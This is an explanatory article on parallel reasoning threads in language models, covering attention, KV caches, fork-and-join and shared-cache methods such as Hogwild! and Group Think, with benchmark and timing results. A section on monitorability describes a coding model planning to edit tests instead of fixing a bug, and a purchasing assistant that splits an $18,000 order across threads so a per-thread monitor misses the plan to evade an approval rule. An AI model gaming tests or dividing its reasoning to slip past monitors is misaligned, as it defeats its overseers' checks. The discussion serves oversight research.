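# Parallel reasoning threads in language models: how they are built, joined and monitored

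## How a language model writes its reasoning, and what running several threads changes

Parallel reasoning is a family of methods in which one language model writes several reasoning texts at the same time and draws on all of them for a single answer. Most language models instead write one text from beginning to end, working through the problem before giving the answer. That text can run to tens of thousands of words, and the user waits while the model writes it. Splitting the work can shorten the wait and sometimes improves the answer, but a person checking the model no longer has a single text to read from top to bottom.

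### One token after another

A language model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of weights, numbers that stay fixed once training ends. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. The transformer in that paper was already autoregressive, meaning that it generated each new token based on the ones before it. Because of this dependence, the model has to generate tokens in order.

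A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before or alongside its answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example: if there are 3 cars in a parking lot and 2 more arrive, how many cars are there? A model could reply "5" straight away. With a chain of thought, it first writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, before answering. The extra text helps because it becomes input, so once the model has written "3 + 2 =", it can use that text to produce the next token.

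The drawing-on happens through attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To work out what matters at the current position, it multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far (a dot product, which is large when the two lists point the same way), turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, where d_k is the length of a key:

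$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

When the text ends in "3 + 2 =", the query comes from "=". In an example with invented numbers, its scaled scores against "3", "+", "2" and "=" are 3, 1, 3 and 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 46, 6, 46 and 2 percent. The result at that position is mostly a blend of the values of the two digits, which later layers can turn into a high probability for "5". A real model repeats this many times. Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and computes 64 queries per token in each of them.

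An attention mask specifies which tokens a given token may attend to. The software enforces it by setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. The usual mask is causal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as letting a token read from the past and present but not from the future. The mask matters more in parallel reasoning than in ordinary use because it can also hide one thread from another.

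Later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the network has computed them. The software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and each new pass computes keys and values only for the newest token. This avoids a lot of repeated computation but uses a lot of memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the cache size for Llama-3-70B: 2 (a key and a value) × 80 layers × 8 key-value pairs per layer × 128 numbers each × 2 bytes per number, or 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes of cache, in addition to 140 gigabytes for the weights.

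Attention as described so far ignores the order of tokens, which matters in expressions like "3 − 2". Many models handle this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* explains that rotation is a good choice because moving a query and a key along by the same number of places turns both by the same extra angle, which leaves their dot product unchanged. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. For example, a query at position 105 and a key at position 103 get the same score as they would at positions 5 and 3.

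Some parallel methods depend on this detail. Yandex Research's *The KV cache as an agent runtime* points out that software can store a stretch of cache once and make it appear at different places in the text for different threads by rotating the query instead of the stored keys. Hogwild! Inference, a 2025 method that lets several copies of a model read one another's cache as they write, relies on this technique.

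### Why a second thread costs so little

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most of these models, spends most of a forward pass waiting for the model's weights to arrive from the memory next to its arithmetic units. For one token, each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and occupies two bytes in the common 16-bit format, so the chip performs about one operation per byte fetched. By Singh's calculation, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it needs to fetch a byte. At those rates, fetching the weights of a 32-billion-weight model takes about 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The chip has to fetch all the weights again for the next token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each weight is used once per step and that the arithmetic units are otherwise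 idle.

A prompt's tokens, by contrast, all exist from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it fetches for the whole prompt. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe the main divide in running language models as the one between processing a prompt, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed, and writing, which is limited by memory. They expect the divide to widen. Between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold.

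Running several threads makes use of the idle time. If a model is writing two texts, it can fetch its weights once to compute the next token of both. Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) timed this in *Hogwild! Inference* with a compressed version of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a single Nvidia L40S GPU.

| Threads | Time per forward pass, text of 1,024 tokens | Time per forward pass, text of 16,384 tokens | Time to write 16,384 tokens, all threads together |
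|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7 ms | 54.5 ms | 853.5 s |
| 2 | 55.1 ms | 58.3 ms | 454.4 s |
| 4 | 58.1 ms | 66.4 ms | 239.2 s |

A pass with four threads takes 17 percent longer on the short text and 22 percent longer on the long one, but it produces four tokens instead of one. Part of the extra time is overhead from the shared cache, which independent threads would not need.

Running several threads on one chip can save less time when the context is long or the server is busy. Threads share the weights, but each also has its own cache, which the chip must fetch too. *Multiverse* (Yang, An and colleagues), a project that trains a model to fork its own reasoning, estimates that for a 32-billion-weight model with 4,096 tokens of context, fetching weights takes 99 percent of the time when the chip serves one text. At 32,768 tokens, fetching the caches takes longer than fetching the weights as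 the number of texts grows, and adding texts no longer brings the arithmetic units into full use. Threads that fork from the same text can share one stored copy of the part they have in common. A company that serves many customers already groups their requests so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them, so a busy server may have no spare arithmetic capacity for a second thread. The Hogwild! timings come from a chip working on one problem, which is the favorable case.

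Still, long single chains of reasoning cause problems. At the single-thread speed in the table, a chain of 16,384 tokens takes over 14 minutes. Xie and Lian (2026), in *Adaptive parallel reasoning*, report that users with hard tasks can wait tens of minutes or even hours. (Lian co-led one of the systems that their overview covers.) A model that explores five approaches in one text also keeps the four failed ones in its context. Xie and Lian describe how answers get worse as such material builds up and the model has to pick out what still matters. Ma and Patterson add that long chains strain memory.

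The table counts tokens, so it doesn't show that four threads will produce an answer in a quarter of the time. Four threads that all do the same work finish no sooner than one. Even when the work is divided perfectly, some parts must wait for others. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of setup, forks into threads of 2,000, 1,200 and 900 tokens, and then writes a 300-token conclusion. It has written 4,900 tokens, but the longest sequence in which each part had to wait for the one before is 500 + 2,000 + 300 = 2,800 tokens. This sequence is called the critical path, and it sets the minimum wait. Shortening the other two threads would save no time.

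### Threads, agents and diffusion

A thread is one of several reasoning texts that a model writes at the same time. Authors also use "worker", "branch", "path" or "stream" to mean much the same thing, and some use "thread" more narrowly. In *ThreadWeaver*'s (2025) formal definition, a model spawns child threads that cannot read one another until they join. Their outputs are then concatenated or summarized, and the parent thread continues from the result. This pattern is called fork and join. Xie and Lian likewise describe threads as independent, but their survey includes systems in which threads can read each other's half-finished sentences, so it is better to treat independence as a design choice than as part of the definition.

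People easily confuse threads with agents. In a typical multi-agent system, several sessions run separately, each with its own context, and a program outside the model controls how they work together, such as by voting, debating for a set number of rounds, or playing assigned roles. Yandex Research contrasts this with threads over a shared cache, where much of the collaboration is left to the model. A session that receives another's message must also process that text from scratch, while threads with a shared cache can reuse existing keys and values. The two can overlap, since ThreadWeaver's software sends forked threads out as separate requests, much like running several sessions, and Yandex Research suggests that some agent roles could become different views of one cache. Threads are defined by belonging to one piece of reasoning, however the software runs them.

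Diffusion language models also produce many tokens at once, but within a single text. An autoregressive model adds tokens to the end of its text, while a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over repeated passes, not necessarily from left to right. Yang and colleagues call this parallelism at the level of tokens. Threads instead run subtasks in parallel, and each thread still writes its text from left to right.

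The idea of writing several texts at once goes back at least to self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues in which a model writes several independent chains of thought and the most common final answer is used. With 40 chains, the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. In Skeleton-of-Thought, as Rodionov and colleagues describe it, the model first writes a short outline and then works out its points in parallel. More recent work, which *Second Thought* (2026) summarizes, trains models to fork and join threads by themselves.

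### What happens to the reader

Reasoning text helps a model get the answer right, and it also lets a reader check what the model is doing. If a coding model writes that it will edit the tests because the bug is too hard to fix, a reader may catch this before the edit happens. A monitor is a person or a model that reads the reasoning to detect unwanted behavior, and monitorability is how well the monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. The reasoning can be misleading, since a model can write down one justification and reach its answer by another route. But unlike most evidence about a network's workings, it is in ordinary language and often appears before the model acts.

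Another advantage of a single chain is that its full transcript contains, in order, everything the model had to go on at each step. Apart from the random draw, each token depends only on the fixed weights and the tokens before it. The KV cache holds far more numbers than the text has words, but the software could recompute them all from the text. A reader may still not understand what the network did with that text.

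With several threads, this no longer holds by default. If the threads could not see one another, the reader needs to know where each one forked and what the later text took from it. If they could, the reader also needs to know the interleaving, the order in which the tokens of different threads appeared, to tell what each token depended on. Printing two such threads one after the other loses that order. A line in one thread such as "then use the smaller value" may respond to something the other thread had just produced, or it may have come first, and the reader can't tell which from the printed text.

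The content of the reasoning can also be split across threads. A purchasing assistant might run two threads, one establishing that orders under $5,000 need no approval and the other working out how to divide an $18,000 order into four deliveries with separate invoices. Each thread alone looks like routine office work. A monitor that checks one thread at a time could pass both, because the plan to get around the approval rule is visible only when they are read together.

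When reasoning is spread over many threads, a person or an automatic monitor may be unable to follow the whole, even if every thread is readable text. How well they can follow it probably varies between systems, because it depends on how the work is divided, what each thread can access, and how much of the forking, timing and joining is recorded.

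## Deciding what to divide and what each thread may see

Parallel reasoning requires deciding which parts of a problem go to separate threads and how much of one another's writing those threads can read. Some systems let the model decide how to divide the problem because, as Xie and Lian explain, a fixed scheme treats all problems alike, although adding 25 and 42 needs no second thread and an open-ended geometry problem may need several.

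### Branches hidden in ordinary chains

A chain of thought presents steps one after another, even when they don't depend on each other. Yang and colleagues give the example of a problem that requires the prime factors of 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model calculates that 2 appears 18 times, then that 3 appears 8 times, then that 5 appears 4 times. None of these counts depends on another, so separate threads could have produced them at the same time.

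Yang and colleagues looked for parallelizable branches in s1K-1.1, a collection of long reasoning chains that DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote for math and science questions. Over 98 percent of the examples had such branches, about seven each on average. In the DeepSeek chains, about 79 percent of the branches were subtasks or separate cases that all contributed to the answer. Another 19 percent were alternatives, such as competing solution methods, some of which the model later dropped. In the Gemini chains, the shares were closer to 87 and 10 percent.

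Even if a chain has seven branches, they may contain very little of its text, so most of it must still be generated in order. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to fork at such branching points, it wrote only 1.15 to 1.18 times as many tokens in total as its longest sequence contained.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary models could mark the branches themselves. In a prompting test, they gave DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions with a detailed description of every permitted parallel structure. The models marked about 90 percent fewer structures than are hidden in ordinary chains. In a probing test, they trained a small classifier on the final-layer output of three open models to distinguish tokens just before a parallelizable stretch from other tokens. It did about as well as random guessing. They conclude that the models don't truly understand the parallelism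 and only reproduce patterns from their training data.

That conclusion seems too strong. A failed probe shows only that one classifier could not find the information in one layer. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) used probes to recover the dependency graph of a model's reasoning, in which an arrow runs from each step to the steps that rely on it. The graph's properties were easiest to recover in the intermediate layers. Those probes looked for a step's place in the graph, not for the start of a branch, so both results can be right, but the final layer may have been a poor place to look. The prompting test covered models from early 2025. In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) got large pretrained models to divide questions about long documents among threads through prompting alone.

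### Subtasks and trials

Whether every branch has to succeed matters as much as whether the branches are independent. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term subtask parallelism for cases where the answer needs the result of every branch, as with the prime factors. In trial parallelism, the branches test competing ideas, and one success can be enough. The paper's example is a puzzle in which the goal is to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. DeepSeek R1's chain tries 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 = 21, 9 × (10 − 6) − 9 = 27 and several other dead ends before it reaches 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24.

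Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier systems concentrate on subtasks and so miss most of the work that could run in parallel. They labeled the reasoning steps of nine models on 100 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a set of math problems, and 100 from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. Four of the nine show the range:

| Model | Trial steps, OpenMathReasoning | Trial steps, Humanity's Last Exam |
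|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 76.1% |

For all nine models, the share of trial steps was higher on the harder set, where it was above half.

These figures don't necessarily contradict the 19 percent that Yang and colleagues found, because the two teams counted different things on different problems. For example, a chain that branches once and then makes ten failed attempts has one branching point but ten trial steps. The labels are also rough, because a language model assigned them and had to call each step either a trial or a subtask, with no label for a step that must wait for the one before it. The shares are therefore a better measure of what kinds of steps a chain contains than of how much of it could run in parallel. For the commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had only summaries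 of the reasoning, which may leave out failed attempts.

Parason's software adds the output of every trial thread, including the failures, to the text from which the model continues. A failed attempt can therefore shape the conclusion, so it is a mistake to skip the failures when reading the threads, and a record that keeps only the winning thread is incomplete.

### How much time a division can save

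Because the critical path sets the minimum wait, it also limits the speed-up. If S is the number of tokens outside the threads and thread i has length L_i, the most that one fork can save is:

$$\text{speed-up}\le\frac{S+\sum_i L_i}{S+\max_i L_i}$$

Suppose a model writes 200 shared tokens, forks into threads of 300, 500 and 400 tokens, and ends with a conclusion of 100. The total is 1,500 tokens and the critical path is 200 + 500 + 100 = 800, so the speed-up is at most 1.875.

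One slow thread lowers the limit. If the 500-token thread runs into trouble and needs 1,100 tokens, the total grows to 2,100 and the critical path to 1,400, so the limit falls to 1.5. The other two threads finish early and wait. Splitting the original work unevenly lowers the limit even more. Threads of 100, 1,000 and 100 tokens give a limit of 1.15, compared with 2.14 for three threads of 400. No number of threads could raise the limit above 5, because 300 of the 1,500 tokens lie outside the threads. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that must run in order caps the gain from running the rest in parallel.

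Some direct evidence supports counting the tokens on the critical path rather than all tokens. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a driving model whose reasoning fills in a template with known dependencies between its fields. The time to write the reasoning rose linearly with the number of tokens on the critical path, regardless of the total. The language model tested was small, with half a billion weights, and long free-form reasoning may not follow this pattern as closely.

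The formula compares a parallel run with the same tokens written one after another, but a model that reasons in one thread might not have written all of them. In *ThreadWeaver*, the parallel model wrote about 21,100 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest math problems, with a critical path of 16,900, a ratio of 1.25. A comparable model trained to reason in sequence wrote 19,400 tokens, only about 1.14 times the parallel model's critical path. In a separate timing test on 50 math problems, a single thread on one GPU took 162 seconds on average, and parallel threads spread over four GPUs took 142.

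The same caution applies to Parason's headline speed-up of about 1.7, which is total tokens divided by critical path. Zhang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-weight model on examples of parallel reasoning, which gave a ratio of 1.27 and a critical path of 14,100 tokens. Adding the strongest of their rewards for trial branches raised the ratio to 1.71, but the critical path also grew, to 15,700 tokens. The ratio rose mainly because the model wrote more. The extra text raised accuracy from 78.3 to 80.4 percent across three math benchmarks.

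Rewards for subtask branches helped most when the critical path was tightly capped. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the best of these models solved 34.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 16.8 percent without the rewards. In measured time, Parason ran 1.38 to 1.62 times as fast as sequential execution. Dividing the full token count by the sequential times gives 70 to 79 tokens per second, which suggests that the sequential baseline here, too, is the same amount of text generated in one thread.

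Some problems may be impossible to divide. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that several kinds of problem are inherently serial, meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before and no parallel method can shortcut the sequence without giving up correctness. Examples in the paper include simulating the motion of many bodies and answering mathematical questions. The proposal concerns the worst case, so a parallel method might still solve most instances that arise in practice, or get close enough. ThreadWeaver's results do vary considerably by type of problem. Its average speed-up over the sequential model was 1.03 on AIME 2025, where the reasoning chains are long, and 1.53 on Minerva Math, where they are shorter but many contain independent calculations or checks.

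The gain is calculated differently for trials, because a single chain can stop as soon as an attempt works. If the three threads of 300, 500 and 400 tokens are rival attempts and only the 300-token one succeeds, a single chain needs 600 tokens in all when it tries that attempt first and 1,500 when it tries it last. The average over every order is 1,050. Parallel threads that all run to the end take 800, a gain of 1.31. If the successful thread could stop the others, they would take 600, a gain of 1.75.

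Another way to deal with a slow thread is to continue without waiting for it to finish. In *Second Thought*, side branches reason while an agent acts and reads the results, and the main thread then moves on with whatever the branches have produced. Running four branches saved 27.9 seconds per task but added 2.8 seconds by slowing the main thread's writing by 1.9 percent. The branches needed enough time to be useful, and the share of turns that yielded any usable text rose from zero in the shortest time windows to 90.1 percent in the longest.

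### What one thread may read of another

Suppose one thread finds that a problem has no negative solutions while another is still working through the negative cases. Whether the second thread can use this result depends on what it can read.

Suppose one thread makes a discovery that matters to a second. If threads see nothing of one another until the join, as in ThreadWeaver and Multiverse, the second thread continues to the end without it. If they see finished steps, the second can react once the first completes its paragraph. If they see every token immediately, it can react in the middle of the first thread's sentence. *Group Think* (2025) defines this arrangement as one in which each token can attend to all earlier tokens of every other thread, and *LaneRoPE* (Cesa, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) implements a version with a modified attention mask and position encoding. If threads exchange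 only explicit messages, as in the design by Liu and colleagues, the second thread gets the discovery only if the first sends it and the second stops to receive it.

| What a thread can read | Speed | Duplicated work | Ability to replan | Ease of following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the join | No cost for sharing, but the join waits for the slowest thread | Only a good initial split prevents it | Only after the join | Easiest: each thread depends on the shared opening and its own text |
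| Finished steps only | Threads keep writing while updates arrive | A thread can notice it after a neighbor's paragraph ends | After each finished paragraph | Harder: the reader needs to know when each paragraph reached each thread |
| Every token at once | Fastest reaction, with some extra work in every forward pass | A thread can notice it almost immediately | At any token | Hardest: the reader needs the order of all tokens |
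| Explicit messages only | Little to read, but a thread may sit idle until a message comes | Depends on what the sender includes | When a message arrives | Fairly easy: the text shows what passed between threads, if the log also records when |

The main objection to isolating threads is that the initial plan may be bad. Rodionov and colleagues point out that independent threads need a problem that splits cleanly at the start, and that if one thread finds a flaw in the plan, the others may keep working on subtasks that no longer matter. Liu and colleagues add that all information has to pass through the parent thread, whose context grows with the number of threads.

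Rodionov and colleagues also compared three of the four options, leaving out explicit messages. They ran pairs of threads with three models on math problems and had GPT-4o rate the collaboration from 1 to 6. Isolated threads showed no collaboration, and pairs that could read every token scored clearly higher than pairs that could read only finished paragraphs. The ratings covered only how the threads worked together, and a pair can collaborate well without reaching the answer any sooner.

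Threads also don't always use what they can read in other threads. Reasoning models often failed to detect that another thread had already solved their part until they were asked whether their work was redundant, and even then they detected it often but not always. Yandex Research, which develops shared-cache methods, lists duplicated work and poor handling of partial or outdated information among the methods' limitations.

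Outdated information is a particular problem for the reader. Suppose a thread writes "so n must be even" and retracts it two sentences later. If threads are isolated, no other thread can use the claim before it is corrected. When threads read every token, a neighbor may already have built on it, and someone who later compares the two texts will find one thread relying on a claim that the other rejects. Sharing only finished steps makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the correction may come in the next paragraph. In the version of step sharing that Rodionov and colleagues tested, threads also don't pause for updates, so a neighbor's paragraph can arrive while a thread is halfway through a sentence and change how that sentence ends.

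The kind of division probably determines how much visibility is worth this trouble. Independent subtasks lose little from isolation, because no thread needs another's result before the join. Trials can gain more from visibility, but much of that gain comes from stopping once one of them succeeds, which takes only a single message. In Liu and colleagues' work on logic puzzles, a thread that finds a solution reports it to its parent, which doesn't have to wait for the other threads.

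## Running threads over a shared cache without retraining the model

In shared-cache inference, several threads read one another's KV cache while they write, so each has access to every token the others produce. The software leaves an ordinary reasoning model's weights alone and changes only what each new token attends to. The most extensively tested example is Hogwild! Inference, which Rodionov and colleagues built at Yandex, HSE University and IST Austria. It is named after Hogwild! SGD, a 2011 training method in which processors apply each update as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for one another.

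### The same blocks in a different order

Hogwild! divides the cache into one block for the prompt and one for each thread. With two threads, the prompt names them Alice and Bob. A language model continues whatever text comes last, so each thread needs its own block at the end. The order is prompt, Bob, Alice for Alice and prompt, Alice, Bob for Bob. Both orders use the same stored keys and values. Each forward pass produces one token for each thread, and the two most recent tokens can attend to each other within that pass.

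The difficulty is that the same token can need a different position in each thread. Suppose the prompt fills positions 0 to 99, Alice has written 40 tokens and Bob has written 30. In Alice's order, Bob's text occupies positions 100 to 129 and Alice's own text 130 to 169. In Bob's order, Alice's text occupies positions 100 to 139 and Bob's own text 140 to 169. Bob's first token is at position 100 for Alice and 140 for Bob. One pass later, Bob's text is one token longer, so all of Alice's text must move up one position in Alice's order.

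With rotary embeddings, a key's rotation has to match its position, so one stored copy cannot be right for both threads. The engine could process the new tokens again for each thread, but Rodionov and colleagues calculate that the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of threads, so going from two threads to four multiplies it by eight. If n threads each write a token, each of the n tokens needs n versions, and each version has to attend to about n new tokens.

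### Rotating the query instead of the keys

The engine avoids this work by rotating the query. If ρ(x, i) means the list x rotated to position i, then:

$$\rho(q,i_q)\cdot\rho(k,i_k)=\rho(q,i_q-i_k)\cdot k$$

If the rotation is 10 degrees per position, a key at position 3 turns by 30 degrees and a query at position 5 by 50, a difference of 20 degrees. Leaving the key unrotated and turning the query by 20 degrees gives the same dot product.

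Hogwild! applies this to whole blocks. It stores every block as if the block began at position 0, and it rotates the newest query once for each block, by the query's position minus the block's starting position. For the two threads above, the rotations, counted in positions, are:

| Newest token | For the prompt block | For Alice's block | For Bob's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's, at position 169 | 169 | 39 | 69 |
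| Bob's, at position 169 | 169 | 69 | 29 |

The eleventh token in Bob's block has a stored position of 10. For Alice it is 69 − 10 = 59 places back, and for Bob it is 29 − 10 = 19 places back. The two orders require these distances, and the engine produces them without changing the stored key. With n threads, it rotates queries n(n + 1) times, which is 6 for two threads and 20 for four, while there can be thousands or millions of stored keys.

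Reprocessing the text would have another disadvantage. Beyond the first layer, a token's keys and values also depend on what the token attended to when the model wrote it. If Alice used a number that Bob had just produced, Alice's stored values partly depend on that number. Rodionov and colleagues point out that processing the two paragraphs again, one after the other, would prevent the first from attending to the second and could damage these representations. Recomputing the cache of such a run therefore requires both the text and a log of how much of each block was visible at every pass.

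### A shared history and a question about redundant work

On long problems, this simple layout puts too much distance between the threads' latest text. Once Alice has written 5,000 tokens, Bob's latest sentence is 5,000 tokens back in Alice's order, and the threads attend less to each other. Hogwild! therefore treats each paragraph as a step. When a thread finishes a paragraph, the software moves that paragraph's cache to the end of a shared history, and the thread begins its next paragraph from there. Unfinished paragraphs stay in the threads' own blocks, where the other threads can still see each token as it is written. Each paragraph opens with the thread's name and a step number.

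Rodionov and colleagues removed these features one at a time. Without the shared history, accuracy was nearly as good on short runs but fell behind on longer ones. Removing the live view of unfinished paragraphs made accuracy poor on short runs, though it caught up on longer ones. Sharing only finished paragraphs may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on long problems, and it makes the run easier to follow.

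Threads that can see each other's work still need prompting to cooperate. The opening prompt explains the layout, suggests ways to divide or check the work, and tells each thread to switch tasks if another is already doing the same thing. About every 1,024 tokens, the software also starts a randomly chosen thread's next paragraph with the words "Quick check: am I doing redundant work? (yes/no):" and the model continues from there. In one run with threads named Alice and Bob, Bob wrote that Alice was already calculating the x-coordinate of point A, and turned to point L instead. In another, Bob gave no answer and went on setting up an equation. Yakushev's slides about the method, *Parallel LLM Inference*, include the reply "yes, but that's okay."

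The inserted question improved accuracy for a given number of passes. It is written in the first person, so a reader of the transcript could easily mistake it for the model's own doubt.

### Accuracy for the same number of passes

The main experiments gave every method the same budget of forward passes. If a thread had not answered when the budget ran out, the software inserted a one-sentence notice that time was short and made the model give its best guess. Because two threads produce two tokens per pass, Hogwild! generated about twice as much text as a single chain on the same budget.

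Rodionov and colleagues strengthened both parallel baselines, self-consistency and Skeleton-of-Thought. For self-consistency, the model read two independent solutions before answering, which worked better than voting. For Skeleton-of-Thought, the model could continue reasoning after reading the points it had worked out in parallel.

The first test was designed to be easy to divide, with 128 sets of five questions from GSM8k, a collection of grade-school math problems. The score was the share of questions answered correctly. Hogwild! and Skeleton-of-Thought both reached correct answers in fewer passes than a single chain. Even self-consistency helped somewhat, since one of its two attempts might finish early.

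LIMO contains 817 harder math problems that do not divide obviously into parts. Two Hogwild! threads were still more accurate than all three alternatives for the same number of passes, and three or four threads were more accurate still. Six threads were the most accurate on small budgets, but their accuracy leveled off at a lower level, perhaps because so much text exceeded the length QwQ-32B was trained to handle. One thread with the same software and prompt did about as well as an ordinary chain, which suggests that the gain comes from the additional threads.

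In an earlier run on 512 of these problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that a single chain of 16,384 tokens also did well, solving 89.65 percent. Much of Hogwild!'s benefit here is therefore speed.

The method also improved results on 279 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and on the 30 contest problems of AIME 2025, where the models were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. Self-consistency also gained a lot on the programming problems, but the rules favored it because it always received up to 1,024 extra tokens for its final code. The other methods received these tokens only if they had not yet answered.

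OlympiadBench, with 675 math and 236 physics problems, shows how the gain changes on longer runs. These are the percentages that QwQ-32B solved:

| Forward passes | Math, one thread | Math, two threads | Physics, one thread | Physics, two threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 40.9 | 52.0 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| 4,096 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 26.0 | 33.2 |
| 8,192 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 31.4 | 38.1 |
| 16,384 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 36.1 | 39.0 |

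The lead on math shrinks from 11 points to half a point, or about three problems. The lead on physics lasts longer, but two threads hardly improve after 8,192 passes.

### Tokens per second and time to an answer

In the timing test on an L40S GPU, one thread wrote 8,192 tokens in 416.7 seconds. Two threads together wrote that many in 228.0 seconds and four in 120.7, so they were 1.8 and 3.5 times as fast. The speedups fall short of 2 and 4 mostly because sharing the cache makes each pass slower. With 16,384 tokens in the cache, for example, a pass with four threads takes 11.9 milliseconds longer than a pass with one. Slower attention accounts for about 6.6 milliseconds of that and preparing the blocks for another 3.9.

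These rates would mean equally faster correct answers only if each token were as useful as one in a single chain. In one published example, two threads compute the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. One thread, Bob, multiplies the numbers and recognizes 755,161 as 869 squared, while the other, Alice, tries smaller cases, finds the formula n(n − 3) + 1, where n is the largest factor, and also gets 869. Each thread then checks the other's method. Because both threads solve the whole problem, the answer is more trustworthy, but the work isn't halved.

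Interpolating between the measured budgets on OlympiadBench gives a rough estimate of the real gain from using two threads. A single thread needs about 3,460 passes to match the math score that two threads reach in 2,048, or 1.7 times as many. It needs about 10,550 to match their score at 8,192, or 1.3 times as many, and near the end of the range it needs only 1.03 times as many. But each pass with two threads takes 7 to 11 percent longer, which lowers the first two gains to about 1.5 and 1.2 and eliminates the third.

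In physics, by contrast, the gain was larger than the token rate predicts. Two threads solved more problems in 8,192 passes than one did in 16,384. Splitting the same work in half can't explain that, so the second thread probably helped by making another attempt or by checking the first thread's work.

Rodionov and colleagues also plotted accuracy against actual time on LIMO, and two threads were more accurate than one in the same time. On a conference poster, they reported a speed-up of up to 2.8 times with four threads without loss of accuracy, compared with a 3.2- to 3.6-fold increase in tokens per second.

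### How well the threads collaborate

Rodionov and colleagues had GPT-4o rate pairs of threads on a six-point scale, where 3 meant occasional use of the other's ideas, mostly to recheck them, and 4 meant regular discussion and reuse. The ratings covered the first 4,096 tokens that each thread wrote for LIMO problems. Isolated threads scored lowest, threads that shared finished paragraphs scored higher, and threads that shared every token scored highest. No pair received a 6.

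The ratings are weak evidence for anything beyond that order. On 100 runs with token-by-token sharing, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.34, so the two shared about 12 percent of their variation. A correlation is bound to be lower, though, when all the runs come from one setting. GPT-4o read each thread's paragraphs joined into one continuous text, so it could see that Bob mentioned Alice's formula but not what Alice had written by then. This is an early sign that concurrent reasoning may be hard for an automatic reader to follow without timing information.

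Qwen3-1.7B, and to a lesser extent the 4-billion-weight version, strayed from the task. Qwen3-14B stopped improving on physics after about 4,096 tokens because it kept reconsidering its answers and replaced some correct ones with wrong ones. Besides overlooking each other's finished work, threads could miss a mistake that another thread had found. Rodionov and colleagues list smaller models and longer contexts as the method's main limits. They caution that the better results from larger models don't prove that larger models collaborate better.

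### Fixed positions in Group Think

*Group Think*, which MediaTek Research published a month after Hogwild!, also lets threads see each other's tokens as they are written, but it reserves each thread's positions in advance. In one example, the prompt ends at position 100, and each of two threads has a 10-token introduction and space for 50 more tokens. The first thread writes in positions 111 to 160 and the second in 171 to 220. The engine fills both ranges at once and adds the tokens to a single cache in the order they are written: 111, 171, 112, 172 and so on.

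No key has to move, so the ordinary attention code works, and a server can process such a request alongside normal ones. The cache also preserves the order in which the tokens appeared. But someone has to set each thread's length beforehand, and the token at position 112 attends to one at position 171, 59 places ahead, which never happens when a model processes ordinary text.

A second version, for personal devices, gives each thread its own sequence and reserves space for the other threads before that thread's text. With four threads of up to 500 tokens each, a thread's text begins after 1,500 reserved positions.

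The tests used Llama models that had not been trained to work this way. When listing 100 items, such as boys' names, N threads were at first almost N times as fast as one, but the advantage shrank as the list filled up. On a shortest-path problem with five nodes, each of four threads needed half as many tokens as a single chain. On small programming tasks, four or more threads came close to a solution, while a single chain stalled well short of it.

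Threads that couldn't see each other did about as well on small budgets as threads that could, because coordination uses up tokens. Seeing each other helped more with more threads and longer texts, where isolated threads repeated each other more.

These results are weaker evidence about finished answers than the Hogwild! tests are, because the score counted correct pieces anywhere in the threads' combined text. A program could score well before any thread had assembled it. Speed was measured in tokens per thread, not seconds.

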